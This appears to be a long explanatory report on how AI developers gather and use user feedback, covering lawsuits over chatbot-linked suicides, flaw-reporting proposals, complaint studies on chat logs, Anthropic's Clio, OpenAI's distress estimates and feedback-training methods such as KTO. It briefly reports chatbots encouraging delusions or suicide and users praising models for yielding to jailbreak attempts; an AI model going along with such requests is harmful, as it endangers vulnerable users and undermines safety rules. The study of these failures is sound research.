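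The case is now part of a group of related suits. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the suits coordinated and paused them until a trial judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 suits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12. By July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. Coordination lets the plaintiffs share discovery, the process in which each side must hand over documents. Those documents may eventually provide better evidence of why OpenAI changed its safeguards than anything now public.

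Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's death in 2024. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed to a settlement that commits them to new safety features for users under 18. That commitment is much better evidence that a lawsuit changed a product than the timing of a blog post, but the terms are not public, and the companies may have planned some of those features anyway.

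A court order can also apply to a single account. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker locked out of ChatGPT until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order prevented OpenAI from restoring it but required no change to the model.

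### A standard report for flaws

Regulators and courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a way to report problems earlier. It borrowed from software security, where outsiders routinely send companies structured bug reports and companies sometimes pay for them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) quotes Longpre complaining that people either email AI flaws to a developer and hear no more, or shame the company on social media.

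A "flaw" here means behaviour that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has hurt anybody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes that a report should identify the system, give timestamps, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. The report should also name the violated policy and include tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the reporter should state how often the bad answer appears for relevant prompts.

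A thumbs-down contains none of this information except what the company can attach from the chat. Someone reporting the invoice error in the proposed format, as a reliability flaw, might ask for the total of a 31-day month in 50 fresh chats and find that 18 of the formulas leave out the last day. That is a failure rate of 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%. A developer could run the same test on the current model and again after a fix. The original thumbs-down recorded only one failure, so nobody could tell whether the model makes the mistake every time or once in a thousand attempts.

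Models built in similar ways often share flaws, so the proposal includes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, companies that build apps on the model, hosting services and government agencies. The public would see the report after a delay, to give companies time to fix the problem. The proposal also calls for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, because terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that finds flaws.

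The centre does not exist in that form, but part of the plan does. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI as a working demo (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Users answer questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and sends it to the proper authorities instead. It then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. For now, it delivers reports to only a few organisations.

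Reporters using FLARE-AI are also asked to rate harm to individuals and harm to society separately. Researchers the team consulted had pointed out that sycophancy may look minor in one chat but do serious damage across millions. A thumbs-down rates one message, so it can't record the two kinds of harm separately.

### Would anyone read the reports?

Developers already get many reports they can't do much with. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) described reports about one-off problems, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that gets a model to reveal data. Sorting these takes staff time. Reproduction steps and a measured failure rate should help, since a developer can rerun the test and rank a flaw that appears once in 500 attempts below one that appears once in three. But someone still has to rerun the tests, and the proposal moves some of the work onto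 reporters, who are usually unpaid.

Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts might flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of exact wording. If one submission can go to dozens of recipients, each has to deal with the duplicates, so good grouping matters more than it does for a form that serves a single company.

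False reports are harder to handle when the sender is anonymous. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymity. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it makes follow-up questions and verification difficult. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to give them. For many technical flaws, the sender's identity matters little because the developer can try the prompt. But to check a report that a relative became delusional over three months of chats, somebody needs the chat log and probably has to talk to the family.

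Recipients also need more detail than reporters will fill in. Developers want to know the model version, the settings, the country and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows others when earlier answers make them relevant. This seems sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it gets more flaws fixed, and Longpre and colleagues list that question as future work.

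### Cases without a denominator

Public records are most useful for severe harm to identifiable people. In-product feedback is especially weak here, because a user who has died can't leave feedback, and one who has come to believe a chatbot's delusions may rate its answers highly. Relatives can see what happened and sue, and a court can order the company to produce the conversation. If the evidence holds up, a single case proves that the failure is possible and shows the sequence of messages that led to it.

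These records can also show that a company had been warned, so a complaint that changed nothing at the time might still count as evidence years later. After Garcia settled, one of her lawyers asked the FTC for its internal assessments of how chatbots harm children. Law Street Media interprets the request as preparation for future suits, in which it matters whether a company could have foreseen the harm.

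The same records are nearly useless for estimating how common a failure is. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 93 complaints in a year is fewer than one per million. The share of users who had a serious problem can't be inferred from that rate, because most people with a problem never think of writing to the FTC. Some of the 93 complaints may also be mistaken, and the records don't show how many are or how many problems went unreported.

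A change in the number of complaints is also an unreliable measure of a change in harm. If the suits against OpenAI rise from two dozen to 50, harm may have grown, or more families may have read about Adam Raine and found a lawyer. Any estimate of how often harmful conversations happen has to start from the chats, including the ones nobody complained about.

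## What conversation logs show about complaints and abandoned chats

AI companies rarely let outsiders read their logs, so most independent research relies on two public collections. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. WildChat is closer to everyday use, because Arena users come to test the models, so their chats are shorter and include more odd or vague requests. The models in both collections are old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models, though people probably still complain in much the same ways.

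### Five kinds of feedback

Liu and colleagues closely read 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first in each conversation. They took their five types of feedback from *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), an earlier paper by Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

| Type of feedback | What the user might write about the March formula |
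| --- | --- |
| Praise | "Thanks, that matches my total." |
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant every invoice dated in March." |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "It leaves out 31 March." |
| Asking for clarification | "Which dates does this cover?" |

Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement was fairly good when choosing between praise, complaint and neither, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa fell to 0.60 when they also had to distinguish the four kinds of complaint.

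The next table gives the share of messages that contained feedback, by their position in the chat. Nearly all of it was negative.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The paper's totals don't agree. The text gives 443 annotated turns, the statistics table gives 227 and 206, which add up to 433, and the counts by position add up to only 327. Most of the gap between 433 and 327 probably comes from opening messages, which the table's totals seem to include even though they can't contain feedback. Liu and colleagues dropped one faulty LMSYS conversation, so there should be 108 opening messages, and adding them to 327 gives 435. The 443 may be a typo for 433. These discrepancies don't affect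 the percentages much, because the percentages depend only on the counts by position.

The percentages are still far too high to describe chats in general. The LMSYS conversations came from a set selected for the earlier paper because they contained feedback. Liu and colleagues call the WildChat conversations a random sample, but all 34 have at least two user messages, while most WildChat conversations have only one, so they must have sampled from the longer chats.

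There is also a selection effect within each chat. People who get what they need from the first answer leave, so those who write a fifth message are the ones who still want something. The rise to 99% therefore doesn't show that answers get worse as a chat goes on.

The definition of feedback is broad, too. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the labels afterwards.

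### Praise for the wrong answers

Users sometimes praise a model for answers that its developer wouldn't want it to repeat. From each collection, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective API, an automated tool for rating toxic language. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with an inappropriate request. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules. The praise encouraged the model to continue, and a model trained on it would learn to give in more easily.

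It's hard to tell how common this is. The difference in toxicity was small, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise. When they tested it on their own labelled conversations, only 26% of the messages it marked as praise were correct, so many of the 1,000 "praised" prompts in each collection may not have received any. The two collections also differed on prompt quality, a score that averages seven criteria such as specificity and domain knowledge. Praised prompts scored lowest in LMSYS (0.181, against 0.311 for random ones) but highest in WildChat (0.331 against 0.314). The problem may occur mostly on sites where people go to test models.

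Most complaints in these logs are about answers the model gave rather than refusals. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by grouping the models' answers by similarity. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate was about the same whether the user then complained, praised the answer or did neither.

The detector was also weak on complaints. In whole conversations it found 58% of them, but only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. It would flag about 195 messages for every 100 real complaints, so a developer using it to count complaints would get nearly twice the true number. Liu and colleagues also report that it found only 36% of feedback of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with the 58%, since nearly all the feedback was negative. In three-message excerpts, which always ended in feedback, it found 69%.

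Some genuine complaints don't help improve the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The next person who asks for pasta may want cheese. They had a model decide whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to all users who ask the same thing, and it decided that 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. The March complaint would pass this test, since anyone who asks for a monthly total wants the last day included.

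### Chats that just stop

Three people could get the faulty March formula, close the window for different reasons and leave identical logs. The first has no invoices dated 31 March, so gets the right total and is satisfied. The second gets a phone call and forgets about the formula. The third sees that the total is wrong, gives up and adds the invoices by hand.

Researchers have made very different guesses about what it means when a user changes the subject, so depending on the method, it could count for the answer, against it or not at all. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* mentions that a user who moves on to the next question may be satisfied, though the paper counts only clearer signs, such as "thank you!" or a repeated question. Microsoft found that switching topic was a common sign of dissatisfaction among Copilot users. *BoRP* (2026), which scores users' acceptance of answers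 from 1 to 5, gives a neutral 3 both to users who express no opinion and to those who jump to an unrelated topic.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for failures that users didn't complain about. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 100,000 English WildChat conversations for the study and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user caught one problem and missed another. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends without a resolution and the user doesn't say anything is wrong.

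The 79% partly reflects how short the chats are. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer chats, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. That is a better estimate of how often users who keep writing don't complain about a failure, but a model classified the chats as failures, and the users never confirmed this.

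Labels for walkaways are even less reliable. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the raw transcripts, they agreed on whether a chat was a walkaway only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. Potts and Sudhof then gave both models a list of tags describing each conversation instead of the transcript, and the kappa rose to 0.81. One of the tags records that the user abandoned the thread. The higher agreement shows that the two models interpret the tags in the same way, but it doesn't explain why the person left.

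Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The estimated failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The drop in failures is more informative, although one of the newer models was also the judge.

Users who complain in the chat often leave without saying whether their problem was fixed. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* reports figures from Searchable, a marketing firm that collected 8 million messages from people who had agreed to share them. When users pointed out a problem plainly, the chatbot had fixed it by the end of the conversation in 41% of cases and had not in 24%. When they swore about it, those figures were 31% and 35%. About a third of the problems in each group had no clear outcome. This is weak evidence from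 a self-selected group, and it doesn't show that swearing makes answers worse, since people may swear more at problems the chatbot can't solve.

A company has more evidence than readers of a public dataset. It may be able to see whether a user who asked for a formula copied it, or opened a new chat ten minutes later and asked for it again, which suggests that the first answer failed. Copying suggests that the user wanted the answer, but the formula could still be wrong, and the user might not notice until the totals don't match. There is less to interpret when the model ends a conversation, because the user can't send another message in it.

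### Guessing the rating from the chat

Most users don't rate answers, so developers use models to estimate how satisfied they were. SPUR, the scoring guide Microsoft built for Copilot, scored 77.4 when compared with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On the same test, a classifier based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) scored 57.0, and an open-source reward model scored 17.8. Microsoft attributes the reward model's low score to training on other people's preferences, which may differ from those of the person in the chat. The score may also depend on the cutoff Microsoft chose between good and bad rewards. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that an answer with a high reward pleased the user.

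Some reported accuracies are less impressive than they look. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 classified signals of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but its precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of true signals it found) were both around 73%. So for every 100 real signals, it missed about 27 and raised about 27 false alarms. Those 54 errors made up 8.3% of all cases, which means about 15% of cases contained a real signal (8.3 / 0.54). A program that always answered "no sign of satisfaction" would have been right about 85% of the time.

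Other studies check a model's ratings against outside readers. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model gave each answer a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, and manual reviews agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers looked at the quality of the answer and at words of thanks or annoyance. A programmer who threw the code away without comment would leave no such words, so the reviewers and the model could easily make the same mistake about whether the programmer was satisfied.

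Users also rate on different scales. One gives a 5 to any answer that works, while another gives the same answer a 3. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) addresses this with an evaluator that adjusts its estimates to each person's scale, using their past ratings and chats. The method seems sensible, but it requires the developer to link a user's ratings over time. Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so it couldn't apply the method to its thumbs data without changing that promise.

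*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) adds that methods designed to judge a whole conversation may not work well for a single message. A developer needs methods that judge single messages to find the answer that went wrong. If the invoice user gets a bad formula, complains and then gets a good one, a high score for the whole chat would hide the error.

All these methods can sort chats so that staff read the likely failures first. They are less reliable for estimating how many users are unhappy, because even Microsoft's test included only users who gave ratings.

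### How to correct for who rates

Ratings can greatly overstate how often an assistant fails. In an invented example, an assistant gives 10,000 answers and users are unhappy with 1,000 of them, a true failure rate of 10%. Unhappy users rate 8% of the time and happy users 2%, so the developer receives 80 thumbs-downs and 180 thumbs-ups. The failure rate among the 260 rated answers is 80/260, or 31%, about three times the true rate.

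A developer who knew how often each group rates could undo the bias by dividing each count by the group's rating rate:

unhappy: 80 / 0.08 = 1,000

happy: 180 / 0.02 = 9,000

true failure rate: 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%

You can make the same correction knowing only the ratio between the two rates. Unhappy users are four times as likely to rate, so each thumbs-up counts four times as much as a thumbs-down. That gives 80 / (80 + 4 × 180), or 10% again.

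The developer can't work out this ratio from the ratings. If it assumed that unhappy users were only twice as likely to rate, it would calculate a failure rate of 18%. If it assumed they were eight times as likely, it would get 5%. Both assumptions fit the 260 ratings exactly as well as the correct one. Without any assumption about who rates, the developer knows only that at least 80 users were unhappy and at least 180 were happy, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98.2%.

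Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove this bias. The developer could instead pick 500 answers at random and ask the users who received them whether they were good. If all of them replied and 50 said no, the developer could estimate that users find 10% of answers bad, give or take about 3 percentage points. In practice, many users would ignore the question, which would bring back some of the bias. But there is less room for bias when half of users answer a prompt than when 3% press a button.

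The ratio can also change. If the developer makes the thumbs-down button larger, complaints may rise while the answers stay the same. In some products, happy users may rate answers more often than unhappy ones, which would make the thumbs-down share too low instead of too high.

This method estimates the share of unhappy users, which may be smaller than the share of wrong answers. Suppose another 500 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, but the users didn't notice and behaved like other happy users. The ratings would look the same and the corrected rate would still be 10%, but the true error rate would be 15%. To find those errors, a person or a program has to check the answers directly.

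### Reading logs with Clio

No company can have people read millions of chats a day, and users wouldn't want it to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without showing the conversations to analysts.

Clio starts by extracting "facets" from each chat. Some are counts, such as the number of turns. For others, a model answers a question about the chat, such as what task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details. The invoice chat might be summarized as "write a spreadsheet formula that totals one month's invoices".

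Next, Clio turns each of these short descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. It groups them with k-means, a standard method that starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each description to the nearest one. The method then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The March request would be grouped with other requests for spreadsheet formulas.

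A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private information. Because there can be thousands of groups, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow tasks. Analysts explore the groups on a map and can colour them by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

Clio also drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model checks the finished summaries and removes those that still contain private details. Anthropic tested this on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper from outside the company, has since challenged that protection.

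Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or under $500 per million, so cost is not an obstacle. But the test measured how well Clio sorts chats by topic, and a system that recognises a request for a spreadsheet formula may still fail to detect whether the formula works.

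A developer could use the same method to study complaints by adding a facet such as "what did the user object to?" If several hundred people wrote that their monthly totals were too low, the method would probably produce a group for that problem. If only a dozen did, the minimum group size that protects their privacy might also hide the complaint. A summary such as "users report wrong totals" also leaves out 31 March, so an engineer would still have to reproduce the error or get permission to read some of the chats.

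Anthropic has used Clio to study what people do with Claude and to improve its safety systems. It found and banned a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that wasn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic also looked for groups of chats that its safety classifiers flagged too often or too rarely. Finding the groups flagged too rarely is more useful, because someone who asks for a harmful answer and gets it has no reason to report it.

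### Distress that users didn't report

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. The figures below come from OpenAI's own measurements of conversations, so they include people who never complained.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
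| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder calculated that 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people are counted in more than one row. For comparison, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, on all subjects.

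The estimates are rough because it's hard to count rare events with an imperfect detector. For example, if 100 out of a million conversations involve a real emergency, a detector might find 90 of them and wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the rest. It would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than 90% of its 1,090 flags would be wrong. A developer who reported the raw count would overstate the problem elevenfold. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. It doesn't give its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the numbers.

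A conversation can show signs of distress even when ChatGPT answers well, for example by directing someone with suicidal thoughts to help. OpenAI measured bad answers separately, using detailed guides to what the model should and shouldn't do in such conversations. It then trained the model on this behaviour and estimated that undesired answers in live traffic fell by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave only these relative changes, which don't show how many people got a bad answer. A 65% fall could be from 20% of answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

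OpenAI wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them and measured the improvement against them, so an outside check is valuable. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. That supports the claim of improvement, but OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and the live-traffic figures compare the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5, not GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts who read the whole answer often disagree about whether it is bad.

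This is one of the clearest public cases of a company changing a model because of what it measured in conversations. Lawsuits and regulators were already pressing OpenAI on the same subject, so the logs may not have been the reason it started. With the logs, OpenAI could estimate the size of the problem and check whether the new model behaved better in real use. It could not have done this with the 93 complaints or a count of thumbs-downs. The method still depends on recognising the danger in the text. In a follow-up in May 2026, OpenAI said signs of risk can be spread over many messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations, and called detecting them a difficult, long-term challenge.

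## Experiments on whether user feedback improves answers

Before a complaint found in a log can change a model, the developer has to turn it into something the model can train on. Researchers disagree about how much of the complaint is worth keeping. Some methods use only the fact that the user was unhappy, while others also use what the user said. To compare them, suppose the invoice user replies to the faulty formula with "It leaves out 31 March."

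### Learning only that the answer was bad

The simplest method ignores the user's words and labels the formula "bad", as a thumbs-down would. The usual reward-model training also needs a better answer to compare it with, which this user hasn't supplied. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that trains on single labelled answers. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

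For each answer, KTO computes a loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

good answer: loss = λ(good) × (1 − sigmoid(β × (r − z)))

bad answer: loss = λ(bad) × (1 − sigmoid(β × (z − r)))

where r = ln(probability of the answer now / its probability before training)

- r measures how much more likely the model has become to give this answer. It starts at 0 and turns negative if the answer becomes less likely. It replaces the reward model's score, so KTO needs no separate reward model.
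- z is the reference point. It measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version, as the average of r over the answers it would now write.
- β sets how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z. A common value is 0.1.
- λ(good) and λ(bad) are weights for the two kinds of answer, normally both 1.

Before training, r and z are both 0, so the loss for the March formula is 1 − sigmoid(0), or 0.5. If training makes the formula 1,000 times less likely while z stays near 0, r falls to −6.9 and the loss falls to about 0.33. Small changes to each token's probability can produce that factor of 1,000, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

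The reference point z discourages the model from making a good answer more likely by shifting all its answers in the same direction, because z then rises along with r and the loss hardly falls. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each request with an answer to a different request in the same batch, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with 0.

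The loss also flattens when r is very far from z, so the answers that are hardest to learn from have little effect on the model. This partly protects the model against mistaken ratings, such as a thumbs-down on a correct formula, but it may also keep it from learning from some correct ratings.

Chat logs contain far more complaints than praise, but giving good answers more weight in training can compensate for that. If there is one good answer for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting the weight on good answers, λ(good), between 10 and 15 and the weight on bad answers, λ(bad), to 1.

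In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers. In one test, it beat DPO with 72% less training data. However, the labels came from existing preference datasets, so these results don't show how well KTO works on complaints that users make in passing.

KTO makes the whole March formula less likely, including the parts that were right, and nothing in the training example shows that 31 March should be included.

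### Two ways to use what the user said

In the second method, a model reads the request, the faulty formula and the correction, and writes a new formula that includes the last day. The developer can train the assistant to imitate the new formula, or treat the two formulas as a preference pair and use DPO:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × (r(rewrite) − r(original)))

r has the same meaning as in KTO. It starts at 0 for both the rewrite and the original, which gives a loss of 0.69, and training reduces the loss by making the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The rewrite gives the assistant an example of a correct formula, but the example's quality depends on the rewriter. If the rewriter just changes 30 to 31, the formula works for March, but a model that learned to end every month on the 31st would get April wrong.

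The third method doesn't need a new answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the model the original request again, with the user's later reply added as a hint. They don't let it write anything. They only compute how likely each token of the old answer would have been if the model had seen the reply first:

signal for a token = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

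Suppose the model gives the token "30" in the end date a probability of 0.60, but 0.05 when the user's reply, "It leaves out 31 March," is added to its input. The signal is ln(0.05 / 0.60), about −2.5, so training makes "30" much less likely there. If the name of the spreadsheet function has a probability of 0.90 with or without the reply, its signal is 0 and training doesn't change it. Averaged over many sampled answers, this moves the model towards the answers it would give with the user's reply in its input.

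The method depends on the model understanding the complaint. If the user writes only "that's wrong", the model has to find the missing day itself. This method can't use a thumbs-down without a message, although KTO can.

The method also handles changes of subject without a special rule. When Kleine Buening and colleagues followed a draft email with an unrelated arithmetic problem, the signals were close to 0 for every token. Occasionally a change of subject made the earlier answer slightly more likely, as mild praise would.

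### Answers written with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether the text of a complaint adds anything to the label. They took 1,000 conversations with complaints from each of two datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. For each conversation, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the original request alone and another from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored both new answers.

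On the LMSYS data, the answer written with the complaint won only 48% of the time, even when the reward model was given the complaint. When the reward model was given only the original request, that answer won 19% of the time. The 19% figure is harder to interpret, because an answer that satisfies a wish the user stated later can seem out of place when judged against the original request alone. For example, a vegan recipe is an odd response to a plain request for pasta if the user mentioned being vegan only afterward.

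Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the fine-tuned models on the 80 short two-part questions in MT-Bench, which people wrote for testing, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers to both.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
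| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, without the complaint | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, with the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. It lowered the WildBench score in all four. The largest drop was 20 points, for Mistral trained on WildChat, which is much more than the difference of about a point between repeated training runs.

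Much of the improvement over the original models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a better model. Choosing conversations with complaints didn't reliably help. On WildBench, models trained on new answers to randomly chosen conversations did at least as well as models trained on new answers to the requests that had led to complaints.

Liu and colleagues also trained models with KTO, labeling answers that drew complaints as bad and answers that drew praise as good. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral improved a lot with WildChat data but not much with LMSYS data.

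One explanation they offer for the WildBench result is that the benchmark's requests already state what the user wants. A model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. The training data encourages guessing because each example pairs a request with an answer to something the user hadn't asked for yet.

### LLM judges that prefer the unfixed answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback was useful and that the scoring had hidden this. They tested this partly on errors they had planted, so that they knew what a correct revision had to fix. They took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic, and had a model damage each answer in four ways, which gave 2,000 cases. One way was to delete a crucial detail. For example, a database command that should remove only inactive accounts would lose its condition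 and remove every account.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints that explained how to fix each error. Both Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to fix the answers, once with the complaint and once without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints, after removing those that seemed to express only personal taste. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision resolved the issue.

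| Cases | Model making the repair | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

For Qwen3-8B on the planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, as above, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The tables' figures are probably correct, because they match the averages of their four damage types. The benefit is large in both sets of figures.

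Less specific complaints helped less. According to the tables, Qwen3-8B resolved 80.8% of cases when the complaint gave the solution, about 66% when it only described the problem, and 59.5% when it only said the answer was wrong. The last two figures come from a smaller sample. Even a bare "that's wrong" raised the weaker model's rate by about 10 percentage points, presumably because it prompted the model to look for a mistake.

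Next, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the two revisions to an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. On the real complaints, the judge preferred Gemini's revision without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5%, and called the rest ties. Liu and colleagues had found something similar. The judge should have chosen the revision with feedback whenever only that revision had resolved the issue in the earlier check, but it did so in just 34% of the 215 such cases for Gemini and 54% of the 274 for Qwen.

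On the planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of such cases for Gemini and about 81% for Qwen. The Gemini cases may have been harder for the judge. Gemini 3 Flash could fix most errors without help, so the ones it missed were hard, and the judge was a related model that was not much stronger. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it picked the right answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix alone and 72.2% on problems it could fix only with feedback.

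The revisions made without feedback also contained more changes to tone and layout, which LLM judges tend to favor. A judge that doesn't detect the missing day in the March formula may well choose the wrong formula if its explanation is neater.

### How far the reply answers the original study

The planted errors are good evidence that LLM judges can miss real corrections. People who checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a planted error had been resolved mostly agreed with them (kappa 0.81), but agreement was much lower for real complaints (kappa 0.24). In many of the real-complaint cases where the judge seemed to choose wrongly, the other revision may therefore have been just as good, or the "fixed" answer may not have been fixed.

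The test on real complaints is also almost bound to favour feedback, because it measures whether the new answer does what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that was told what the user wanted. The judge that compared the revisions was given the original request but not the complaint, so some of its choices may reflect missing information rather than a bias towards style. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint and 19% of the time when it was not.

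More importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the complaint in the prompt and looked at the next answer, without training a model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but the 20-point drop on WildBench was measured after training, on new requests that came with no complaint.

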